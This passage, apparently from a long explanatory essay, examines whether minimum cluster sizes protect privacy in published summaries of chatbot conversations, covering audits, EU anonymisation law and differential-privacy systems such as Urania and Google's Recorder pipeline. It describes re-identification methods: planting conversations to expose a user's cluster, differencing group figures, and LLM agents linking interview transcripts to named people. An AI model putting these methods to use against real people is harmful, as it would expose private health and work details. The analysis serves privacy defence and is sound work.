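The argument therefore depends on the random sampling. Suppose people had 250 million conversations on Claude.ai during the pilot's window, an invented figure. Stanford and Oxford would each have sampled one in 1,000, and about 250 conversations would be in both samples. If Dana's were one of them, Stanford's data might contain a cluster about her request and Oxford's a cluster about her mood, but neither release shows which conversations they share. With only 25 million conversations and samples of the same size,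 about 2,500 would be in both, and the chance that Dana's was one of them would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000.

So Anthropic is largely right about individual conversations if its sampling rates are low, but it does not publish those rates. The rate may have been higher for METR, whose sample came only from consumer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who had let the company train models on their data.

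Even when each release uses a fresh sample, a reader can combine facts about groups. Suppose a cluster summary mentions night-shift nurses at small rural hospitals but leaves out the region, so that 4,000 nurses fit. If another release showed that nearly all such conversations came from one region, the reader could narrow the 4,000 back to the list of 80 nurses. This would work even though the two samples shared no conversations, because both would reflect the same underlying pattern. The Economic Index's categories are mostly too broad for this, but the risk grows as companies publish finer breakdowns.

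The June edition also includes a survey, for which Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude, sampling up to 20 sessions from each person. A respondent might mention the survey to a colleague, who would then know that this person was probably in the data. Readers of ordinary cluster summaries rarely know whether a particular person is in the data. Anthropic published only aggregate results and, to protect privacy, merged occupations that had few respondents. Still, its argument about fresh samples of conversations does not apply to this kind of survey.

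### What a failed attack proves

If the Imperial team had identified one user, that would have disproved any claim that the summaries protect everyone, but its failure to identify anyone is harder to interpret. If the team had tried to find 100 particular people and failed each time, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic does not say how many people the team looked for, or whether it looked for particular people at all.

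The published data also gave the auditors no way to confirm a guess, such as that a certain nurse was in a certain cluster. Cohen had the same difficulty with the edX students, though he had individual records to compare with LinkedIn profiles. Anthropic could let auditors check their guesses by recruiting volunteers and making sure that the sample included the volunteers' conversations.

The audit makes it seem less likely that a stranger could succeed with a low-effort attack. The lab specialises in this kind of work, had the full set of clusters, and noticed a pattern that Anthropic's reviewers had let through, so its failure to identify anyone is better evidence than an absence of public reports would be. But the audit tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the minimum cluster size contributed.

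Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover planted conversations. They argue that auditors learn most when they assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical at the time. That is the right way to test a guarantee, but an audit based on realistic attackers is still useful to a company that wants to know how much it is risking its users' privacy, as long as the company does not present the result as proof.

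### The falling cost of background knowledge

Sweeney had to buy a voter list and match it against medical records. Language models can now do much of this kind of matching with ordinary text. In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to examine 24 of the scientists' interviews. With only a few plain-English prompts, the models linked six interviews to specific scientific publications, which in some cases identified the person interviewed.

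In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) also identified some of the interviewees. They then tested whether models could match accounts belonging to the same person, for example on a discussion site and on LinkedIn. In their best result, 90 per cent of the matches the system proposed were correct, and it found 68 per cent of the true matches, compared with almost none for the best method without a language model.

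Models can also pick out the people who are easiest to re-identify. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), researchers had a model score the privacy risk of the health information in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, which contained more than a million user messages. The highest score meant a high risk of re-identification. The researchers wanted to measure the risk, but someone who obtained such logs could use the same method to choose whom to try to identify first.

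Transcripts are much easier to trace to a person than cluster summaries because they keep one person's details together. Suppose each detail in a text fits one person in 20, and the details are unrelated. Six of them would narrow a population of 64 million to a single person. A scientist describing her research for several minutes may well reveal that many, and an attacker can check a guess against the rest of the interview. A cluster summary might contain two such details, which would leave 160,000 people. It also mixes many users' conversations, so perhaps no one person fits all its details.

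Cheap searches still make summaries somewhat riskier. Clio's auditing model accepts a description that might narrow identification to a few thousand people, and listing them used to take days of work. Assuming a model could find and check each candidate for 20 cents, checking 4,000 nurses would cost $800, less than the credits that Anthropic gave the Imperial team. The list alone would not show which nurses had asked about opioids. But someone who knew another fact about one of them could check whether it fitted any of the other 3,999 without having to find them by hand.

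Under the threat model, what an attacker can afford depends on the price and ability of AI models at the time. The Imperial team used the models available in 2026. Anthropic can repeat the audit when better models appear, but it cannot take back data that people have already downloaded.

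## Whether a size threshold makes data anonymous in law

European law can treat a cluster summary as anonymous even if the company cannot prove that nobody will ever recognise Dana in it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to want their summaries to qualify as anonymous. Whether they qualify depends on whether anyone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The GDPR sets no size threshold like Medicare's ban on counts from 1 to 10.

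### Three questions from 2014

The EU's national data protection authorities, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, broke this test into three questions in *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014): whether someone can still single out an individual in the data, link records about the same individual, or infer information about an individual.

The opinion addresses these questions for each common technique. According to the opinion, k-anonymity prevents singling out, because k people share the same attributes, but does not prevent linkage or inference. In Bob's hospital table, for example, inference remains possible because all four rows in his group list cancer.

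According to the Article 29 Working Party, an effective method prevents all three, so k-anonymity alone would not be enough. In the Working Party's example of anonymous data, which is far more general than a k-anonymous table, a transport company deletes its records of individual journeys and reports only that a route has 160 per cent more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays. A chatbot company, by contrast, usually still has the conversations when it publishes summaries of them.

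### The 2026 draft

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, revised the questions in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). There are again three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of attribute values that relates to a single individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset.
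- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about one identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests. Conclusions that someone could have reached from general knowledge, or from data about the population at large, do not count.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the publisher has to investigate further. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the draft's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing in the answers shows who gave them, so the survey can still be anonymous.

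A k-anonymous table can do worse on isolation under the draft than it did in 2014. In the clinic table, the three patients from N1 share an age band and postcode area but have different diagnoses, so each row is a unique combination and fails No Record Isolation. The three patients from E8 all have depression, so their rows pass that test but fail No Inference. If a publisher varied the diagnoses in the E8 group to prevent the inference, its rows would become unique and fail No Record Isolation.

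The draft also warns that figures about groups can relate to individuals. In one example, a report gives the total pay of a company's six engineers as €550,000. Another report shows that five of them earn €480,000 together, so the sixth earns €70,000. In a second example, a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, which reveals that every member is critical of it. Statistical offices call these problems differencing and group disclosure, respectively.

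The number of people is only one of six factors the EDPB lists for judging how well an attack would work. The others include how much detail the data gives about each person and how much outside information is available. The draft does not set a minimum group size, and digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* notes that the draft also does not explain when to use k-anonymity, suppression or differential privacy.

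It does offer a practical test for inference, in which the publisher produces the release twice, once from the full data and once without a particular person's records. If a reader can draw a conclusion only from the full version, that conclusion depends on the person's data. A company could do this with cluster summaries, but it would need to run each version many times, because a language model may word the same summary differently each time.

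The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final guidelines are meant to replace the 2014 opinion. The law itself may also change, because the European Commission has proposed a new definition of personal data. The EDPB has criticised that definition for going further than the court rulings it is supposed to reflect.

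### A mathematical version of singling out

The 2014 view that k-anonymity prevents singling out conflicts with a theorem by Cohen and Nissim. Their paper *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) defines an attack in which someone who has seen a release writes a description, called a predicate, that is true of exactly one record in the original data.

A description can fit exactly one person by luck. In a dataset of 365 people, "born on 30 April" does so about 37 per cent of the time, and an attacker can write it without seeing any data. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so rare in the population that a blind guess would almost never succeed. A release permits predicate singling out if it helps an attacker write one of these rare descriptions with a much better chance of fitting exactly one person.

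A k-anonymous table can help an attacker. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people and 400 unrelated yes-or-no columns, with each answer equally common. The publisher puts people into groups of five and shows a column's value for a group only where all five agree. Five people agree on a given column one time in sixteen, so each group has about 25 visible values. Only about one person in 34 million would have the same 25 values by chance, so an attacker who reads them from the table can be almost certain that they fit exactly five people in the data.

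The attacker now needs to separate one of the five from the rest. Suppose the original records also contained birthdays, which the publisher deleted. The attacker adds "born between 1 January and 14 March", which is true of a fifth of people. The chance that it fits exactly one of the five is

5 × (1/5) × (4/5)⁴ = 0.41

Without the table, a description this rare would have had about a one in 17,000 chance of fitting exactly one of the 10,000 people.

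With a larger k, members of a group share values in fewer columns, so the attack needs a table with more columns. But once the visible values are rare enough, the size of the group hardly matters. In a group of 50, an attacker who adds the condition "born in the first week of January" still has a 37 per cent chance of isolating one person.

The theorem assumes that the records are independent random draws from a population and that members of a group still differ in ways an extra detail can separate. It also assumes that the publisher leaves enough detail visible for the shared values to be rare, because a table that hides every value is k-anonymous but gives an attacker nothing to use. Cohen and Nissim consider these assumptions mild, and the assumptions are realistic for tables with many columns.

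However, the attacker does not learn anyone's name, or even whether the description succeeded. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that Cohen and Nissim deliberately chose a minimum standard. A method must prevent the attack to satisfy their reading of the GDPR, but it may still be unsafe if it does. Cohen and Nissim also prove that differential privacy prevents the attack, whereas the 2014 opinion was less confident about differential privacy than about k-anonymity.

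Regulators do not have to accept this reading. The EDPB's isolation criterion is whether the published data contain unique combinations of values. The five rows in the example all show the same values, so they would pass, even though the attacker has a 41 per cent chance of isolating someone.

### Applying the theorem to summaries

The theorem is about tables. To apply it to cluster summaries, someone would have to decide whether a record is one conversation or everything a user wrote, estimate how common any description is among all conversations, and choose a cutoff for rarity. The formal definition gives no cutoff for a single release because it concerns what happens as datasets grow.

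A general summary would probably not permit the attack. Dana's cluster has 140 of the 250,000 conversations in a random sample, so its description fits about one conversation in 1,800 overall. An attacker could add details until the description fitted only about one of the 140, or about one conversation in 250,000 overall. But a description that common has a 37 per cent chance of isolating a conversation in the sample even without the summary.

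A rare detail changes this. Suppose one conversation in ten million mentions a nurse taking medication left over from surgery. Without seeing the published description, a reader who guessed that exactly one conversation in the sample mentions this would be right about 2 per cent of the time. If the description includes Ruth's detail, the reader can be fairly sure that at least one conversation mentions it, and probably only one. Placing her conversation in a cluster of 60 does not make the detail less rare.

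Cohen and Nissim prove that publishing one exact count is safe by their definition, but that publishing a modest number of them may not be. If one count shows that only one person in the data was born on 30 April, the number of people born that day who smoke must be 0 or 1, which reveals whether this person smokes. Twenty such counts would give a description that fits about one person in 380 million. A minimum size would block these counts, but readers could still recover some by subtracting one larger count from another.

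### Who might identify someone

Whether data identifies someone depends partly on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders affected by the rescue of Banco Popular Español. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. As PPC Land reports, the court held that such data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people behind it.

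The same file can therefore be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for Deloitte. The EDPB explains that the SRB still had to tell commenters who the recipients of their comments would be, because it could identify the commenters when it collected the data. Similarly, a chatbot company may have to treat a summary as personal data while it can still trace the conversations, even if the summary is anonymous for everyone else.

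The ruling is more helpful to a company that gives summaries to three research teams than to a company that publishes them. If data is public, the EDPB assumes that anybody might be able to obtain it, and the people it says may need to be considered include partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours. In one of its examples, a research institute can leave people who know the patients well out of its assessment, because its table is secure and a leak would be very unlikely to reach them. A company that publishes a summary cannot leave out people who know Mr Oakes well on those grounds, because they might read it.

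The "motivated intruder" in Anthropic's threat model comes from guidance by the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The intruder starts with no prior knowledge of the person, searches public sources and may ask people who know more, but isn't a hacker and doesn't commit crimes to get information. If the intruder would probably fail to identify anyone, that is good evidence that the data is anonymous.

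This makes the test practical, because a company can hire someone to play the intruder, much as Anthropic did with the Imperial team. But the test leaves out people like Mr Oakes, whom the EDPB's draft can include. The draft is also stricter about attackers in other ways. It covers criminals and intelligence agencies where relevant, and advises against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify someone.

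### When a small risk is acceptable

Neither regulator requires the risk to be zero. The Court of Justice requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant in reality, for example because identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. Under this test, the effort an attacker would need matters, whereas a mathematical guarantee must hold against the attackers it covers however hard they try.

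In a large study with a low sampling rate, the planted-conversation attack might have a one in 50,000 chance of success. A regulator could reasonably call that insignificant, although the attack shows that a minimum of 50 does not always protect people. Anthropic also argues that the effort is out of proportion to the reward. This fits the legal test well, because the EDPB allows publishers to weigh the value of what an attacker would learn against the cost.

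The EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person in the dataset, so a company could not offset a high risk to Ruth with a low risk to thousands of programmers. However, an attack does not count if the attacker cannot tell when it has worked. In the draft's example, someone estimates all the salaries at a large organisation and gets one right, but cannot know which one.

Whether data is legally anonymous can also change over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, and says that anonymous data becomes personal data again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. It therefore recommends periodic reassessment.

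### A size rule for Google searches

Regulators have recently had to judge minimum numbers of users for another kind of text, search data. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share this data with rival search engines in anonymised form. According to slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), Google's own terms required that at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had made a search in the past 13 months, and that at least five users shared the same combination of search, result, device and country in the relevant quarter.

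These minimums excluded much of the data because most searches are rare. According to the European Commission, Google's initial offer left out 90 to 100 per cent of unique searches, as reported in PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. The Commission's alternative applies the minimum to the words in a search, so a rare search made up of common words can pass.

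A similar rule for cluster summaries would remove "Elmscote" if fewer than 50 users had typed it. It would protect Ruth less well, because "medication", "left over" and "surgery" are common words that are rare only in combination.

The legal answer depends heavily on context, as a letter from the EDPB's chair on the Commission's plan shows (Talus, 2026). In it, the EDPB accepts that contracts with the rivals can reduce the risk that remains after technical measures, as long as the overall risk is insignificant, but warns that the same measures might not be enough in other cases. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the lawyer Peter Craddock, who argues that the letter is more lenient than the draft guidelines published two months later. Either way, a company that publishes cluster summaries for everyone has no contract with most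 of its readers, so the text itself has to provide nearly all the protection.

### Two summaries under the three criteria

The table applies the EDPB's criteria to Dana's cluster and to the 60 conversations about opioid dependence, assuming that these came from 60 of the 80 nurses who fit the description.

| | "Get advice on disclosing a health condition at work" | "Night-shift nurses at small rural hospitals in one region asking about opioid dependence" |
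|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Passes | Passes, unless the description includes Ruth's leftover medication |
| Linkage | Passes, as there are no individual records | Passes, but staff lists show which 80 nurses fit |
| Inference | Passes, as a very large number of people fit | Doubtful, as each nurse has a 75 per cent chance of being in the cluster |

Dana's summary also does well if the company repeats the process without her data. The cluster would then have 139 conversations and almost certainly the same title, so Mr Oakes would learn nothing more with her data than without it.

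The nurses' summary is harder to judge. The EDPB requires only enough confidence to treat someone differently, and a ward manager might well order a drug test on a 75 per cent chance. But if the company removed Ruth's conversation, the description would probably stay the same and the manager would still put her chance at 59 in 80, or 74 per cent. By this comparison, the inference hardly depends on her data.

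The EDPB could reply that 80 nurses are not the population at large, which it defines as a large group that a publisher knows about only from a sample. The draft's staff survey also supports treating the summary as personal data, because the manager in that example also learns about each person from a figure about the whole team. A cautious company would therefore assume the nurses' summary fails. It could fix this by leaving out the region, which would cut Ruth's chance of being in the cluster to 1.5 per cent. The cluster would still have 60 users, so both versions would get the same result under any minimum cluster size.

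## Thresholds with a provable guarantee, and what they cost

The EDPB's test for inference compares what a company would publish with and without one person's data. Differential privacy turns this comparison into a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any release. It applies to randomized methods, which can produce different releases from the same data.

Liu and colleagues give the standard definition. Let M be the method, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible releases E,

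Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, no release can be more than 2.7 times as likely with Dana's record as without it, or the other way round. If Mr Oakes thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her record is in the data, nothing the company publishes can raise that above 23 per cent, even if he wrote every other record. A δ above zero allows the limit to fail with a small probability, so δ should be tiny.

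A fixed minimum cluster size does not satisfy this definition. Suppose the minimum is 50 and Mr Oakes has planted 49 conversations in a cluster. The cluster appears with probability 1 if Dana's conversation joins them and probability 0 if it doesn't. The condition becomes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which is true only if δ is 1, and a δ of 1 allows a company to publish anything. A minimum of 500 fails the same way when the cluster has 499 other members.

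Exact counts don't guarantee privacy either, even when they are far above the minimum. If the published count for Dana's cluster is 140, someone who knows about the other 139 conversations can tell that there is one more.

### Adding noise to the count

The repair is simplest if the company chooses its labels before it looks at the data and counts each person only once. It then adds a random number to every count, drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This number is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its probability density at z is (ε/2) × exp(−ε|z|). *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* includes the proof that this gives differential privacy with δ = 0. Finally, the company publishes only the labels whose noisy counts are above a threshold τ.

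With ε = 1 and τ = 50, a label with Mr Oakes's 49 planted conversations would appear 50 per cent of the time if Dana's conversation were included and 18 per cent of the time if it were not. The first figure is 2.7 times the second, the largest ratio that the definition allows.

A label that only one person holds appears if the noise is greater than τ − 1, which has a probability of

½ × exp(−ε(τ − 1))

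At ε = 1 and τ = 20, this is about 3 in a billion. For a label that nobody holds, it is about 1 in a billion.

Counts for common topics lose little accuracy. At ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95 per cent of the time, so a true count of 140 would usually be reported as between 137 and 143. At ε = 0.1, the range would be 110 to 170.

If the labels are fixed in advance, the threshold adds nothing to the privacy guarantee. The company could publish every noisy count, including the negative ones, and ε would be the same. The threshold is still useful because it stops readers from mistaking noise for real users.

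The threshold becomes essential if the labels come from the conversations. A label like "medication left over from surgery" exists only because somebody mentioned it, so its appearance alone reveals something. The company therefore needs a threshold that a label with one holder will almost never pass, and δ limits the probability that it does. Liu and colleagues use this formula, rounded up to a whole number:

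τ = (1/ε) × ln((e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1) × δ))

At ε = 1 and a δ of one in 100,000, the threshold is 11, the same as Medicare's minimum. Under Medicare's rule, a count of 11 always appears, but here a label with 11 holders appears only about 27 per cent of the time. The method caps the noise at 11 in either direction, so a label with 23 or more holders always appears. If each conversation can supply five labels, the company has to divide ε and δ by five, and the threshold rises to 55.

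### When sampling can replace the noise

Random sampling is another source of chance. Li, Qardaji and Su (2011), in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy*, proved that it can give k-anonymity a differential privacy guarantee. The publisher includes each record with probability β, groups the sampled records by a rule fixed in advance, and publishes only groups with at least k records. For any ε of at least −ln(1 − β), the guarantee holds with

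δ = the largest value of Pr[Binomial(n, β) > γn] over all n ≥ k/γ − 1, where γ = (e^ε − 1 + β) / e^ε

Here n is the number of people in the full data who belong to the group. With k = 20, a sampling rate of one in five and ε = 1, γ is 0.706 and the smallest possible n is 28. The probability is largest at that n, so δ is the chance that at least 20 of 28 people end up in the sample, which is about 6 in a billion. The average number sampled would be between five and six.

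The theorem works because a group of 20 in such a sample usually comes from about 100 people in the full data, and adding or removing one of those 100 hardly changes how many of them the sample contains. For similar protection, the minimum group size k has to rise with the sampling rate, from 15 at 5 per cent to 22 at 10 per cent, 35 at 20 per cent and 60 at 40 per cent.

If Clio met the theorem's conditions, its guarantee would be very strong. With one conversation in 1,000 sampled, one conversation per user and a minimum cluster size of 50, the formula gives a negligible δ even at ε = 0.01.

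But Clio does not meet the conditions. The grouping rule must not depend on the data, and Clio uses k-means, which moves its cluster centres to fit the conversations. Li and colleagues show the danger with a table that gives the net worth of 20 people as a range from $900,000 to $35 million. If only one person in the town is worth more than $10 million, readers learn that this person is in the table and has $35 million, because that one record determined the range for the whole group. An unusual conversation can similarly shift a cluster's centre and change which other conversations are in the cluster.

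The other problem is that Clio's description of each group depends on the members' own answers, such as Ruth's, whereas under the theorem the fixed rule determines the published text too.

Sampling alone satisfies the definition, but only weakly. If the company samples one conversation in 1,000, any release from that sample satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, because Dana's conversation is absent 999 times out of 1,000. This is true even if the company publishes every sampled conversation in full.

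The theorem also covers only one release from each sample. Suppose one release is "yes" if exactly one of two statements is true: men outnumber women in the sample, or Dana is in it. This reveals almost nothing to a reader who does not know whether men outnumber women. But if a second release gives the share of men, even with noise added for differential privacy, the reader can often work out whether Dana is in the sample.

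Li and colleagues recommend drawing a fresh sample for each release, in which case the ε values add up. Anthropic draws a fresh sample for each study, but it publishes several facets of that sample.

### Urania, a private version of the pipeline

Li and colleagues also allow the grouping rule to depend on the data if the publisher chooses that rule with differential privacy. Liu and colleagues' system, Urania, starts in a similar way. It keeps Clio's open-ended clusters but adds noise at every step where one conversation could affect the result.

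Urania summarises and embeds each conversation as Clio does. These steps need no noise because they handle each conversation separately and the company publishes neither the summaries nor the embeddings. A differentially private form of k-means then chooses the cluster centres, so no single conversation can move them much. Urania assigns Dana's conversation to the nearest centre but never reveals the assignment.

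Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those whose noisy size is below a minimum. If an empty cluster passes by chance, Urania gives it random keywords so that readers cannot tell it apart from the others.

Urania samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. The list can come from public data, or from the conversations themselves with a noisy threshold. The system counts how often the model chose each keyword, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest totals. A model then writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

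Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, explain the two properties behind the overall guarantee. Composition means the ε values of successive steps add up. Post-processing means anything computed only from a private result is equally private. The final model's output therefore cannot weaken the guarantee, and planted instructions cannot make the model reveal a conversation it was never given. If "surgery" is not among the selected keywords for the 60 nurses, Ruth's detail cannot reach the description.

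The noise is larger here than for a simple count because each conversation can affect five keywords. If the ε for this step is 1, the noise has scale 5 and will typically add more than 20 to the count of at least one of the 200 keywords. A real theme has to appear in at least that many of the sampled conversations to stand out.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public set of a million chatbot conversations. They used a topic-finding program to check how many of the topics in summaries from their simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's. They also asked a language model which system's summary better described a conversation. The totals below include an ε of 1 for the cluster sizes and another 1 for the keyword list. The second column, which ignores δ, shows how far a release could raise a reader's suspicion, starting from one in 1,000, that a particular conversation was in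 the data.

| Total ε | Suspicion could rise to | Topics covered | Judgements that favoured Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Over 99.9% | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 75% | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 13% | 8% | 64% |

Without noise, the keyword method covered 91 per cent of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the clustering step, which produced fewer usable centres as the noise increased, and they think a better private algorithm might lose less.

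The judgements in the last column are weak evidence about coverage, because Urania won 64 per cent of them even when it had lost 92 per cent of the topics. When the model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice this loss of detail more than the model did.

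### Urania under attack

Annamalai and colleagues tried their planted-conversation attack on a simplified Urania. Their version published every cluster regardless of size, used a public keyword list that included all the possible diseases, and printed the winning keywords instead of having a model write a summary. They argue that these changes affect the output's usefulness but not the privacy guarantee. The table shows how often the attacker was right when he named a disease.

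| Models | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

The noise can put an unrelated disease among the winning keywords, so the attacker can no longer trust what he reads. The percentages cover only cases where he gave an answer, so they don't show how many people the attack exposed.

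These results give differential privacy only limited support, because it guarantees almost nothing at such values of ε. At ε = 25, a release can be 72 billion times as likely with Dana's conversation as without it. A reader who thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that her conversation was in the data could become 98 per cent sure. At ε = 50, the factor is about 5 sextillion. Annamalai and colleagues chose these values mainly for comparison with Clio's auditing model and write that the values would probably be inadequate in practice. The noise at ε = 25 clearly made this attack less reliable, but the proof does not rule out a much more reliable one.

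The same is true of the earlier test, run at ε = 21, in which Liu and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing against Urania.

Sampling helps much more when ε is already small. Li and colleagues show that sampling at rate β replaces ε with ln(1 + β(e^ε − 1)), if nobody knows who is in the sample. Sampling one in 1,000 reduces an ε of 1 to about 0.002, but an ε of 25 only to about 18.

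### Choosing the topics in advance

Urania's drawbacks come largely from having to discover the clusters privately. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans*, published in 2026, avoids this step by fixing the list of topics beforehand, using public data or separate records. Each protected record contributes a total weight of at most 1, spread over a few topics (three in the main tests). The system adds up the weights for each topic, adds noise to the totals and keeps the topics with the largest results, typically ten. A model writes a summary from these topics and their noisy totals, and a program rejects any draft that mentions another topic or makes a comparison the totals do not support.

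The paper tests this at ε = 1 on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, not on chatbot conversations. A language model rated the summaries for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The new system averaged between 4.7 and 5, and an imitation of Urania averaged 3.7 to 4. But simple noisy counts of keywords or categories scored 5, and the imitation of Urania did as well or better on insight. Each average comes from only three summaries. The model judged each summary only against the noisy data behind it, so the scores do not measure how much the noise or the fixed list left out.

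Google already uses the fixed-topic approach on real users' data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it works in Recorder, the speech transcription app on Google's Pixel phones. If users have agreed to help improve the app, their phones encrypt some transcripts and send them to Google's servers. There, a small language model sorts each transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting, and Google's analysts receive only noisy totals, with ε = 1. The analysts can change the model's instructions freely because the noise protects the totals whatever the instructions are.

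The system can also find categories that nobody listed in advance. In an example from *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026), the model labels one recording "alien encounter", and the system withholds the label because it is too rare.

Unlike Clio's size rule, Google's system also limits what the company itself can see. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and can prove to a phone which program it is running. The phone releases its data only to approved programs, whose code Google has published. An operator might still learn something from indirect signals, such as the length of the encrypted files, according to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*.

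The same paper shows that the guarantee can fail if the system protects the totals but not the limit on how many categories one person may affect. The system sets this limit before adding noise, based on what is typical in the data. Suppose it used the exact 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. An attacker who wanted to know whether Alice's data included an "embarrassing" category as well as a "normal" one could mix her upload with 82 fake uploads that had one category and 17 that had two. The limit would then be 1 if she had one category and 2 if she had both. Google therefore calculates the limit with differential privacy too, on uploads that it does not use for the totals.

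According to Tandon, in June 2026 Google was still processing up to about 100,000 transcripts at a time with a small model, and private clustering was only planned. The current method therefore produces noisy totals for short labels rather than the descriptions that researchers get from Clio.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation, not to everything a user has written. If Ruth has three conversations in the data, the limits multiply, so at ε = 1 a release could be up to 20 times as likely with all three as without them. For someone with 20 conversations, the factor could be up to 485 million. This problem is hard to fix afterwards because a user with many conversations can influence the cluster centres and the keywords of several clusters.

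The semantic-plan system can protect all of a person's conversations together by scaling that person's weights down to a fixed total before it adds noise. In its tests on reviews, the ten topics it chose still accounted for nearly all the weight of the true top ten. But the totals then describe typical users more than typical conversations, because a person with 500 conversations counts no more than one with a few.

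Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee in Recorder as applying to users, but according to the technical paper, the system currently treats each upload separately. The two guarantees are equivalent only if each phone uploads once in the period an analysis covers. Google plans to combine a user's uploads before adding noise.

A strong guarantee also hides rare topics, because a topic that only one person raised must be almost as likely to appear when that person's data is left out. In a test of the semantic-plan system, topics with only a few records seldom made the published list. With Urania, lowering the total ε from 17 to 14 removed 11 per cent of the summaries but more than a third of the topics covered. Liu and colleagues think the private clustering may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. Researchers who study small language communities,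 unusual illnesses or new kinds of misuse could miss the topics they are looking for.

The definition allows a release to reveal facts about groups. If a company counted each of the 60 nurses once and added noise at ε = 1, the published figure would probably be between 57 and 63. The ward manager could still estimate Ruth's chance of being one of those nurses at between 71 and 79 per cent. The release would satisfy the definition because that estimate hardly depends on her data.
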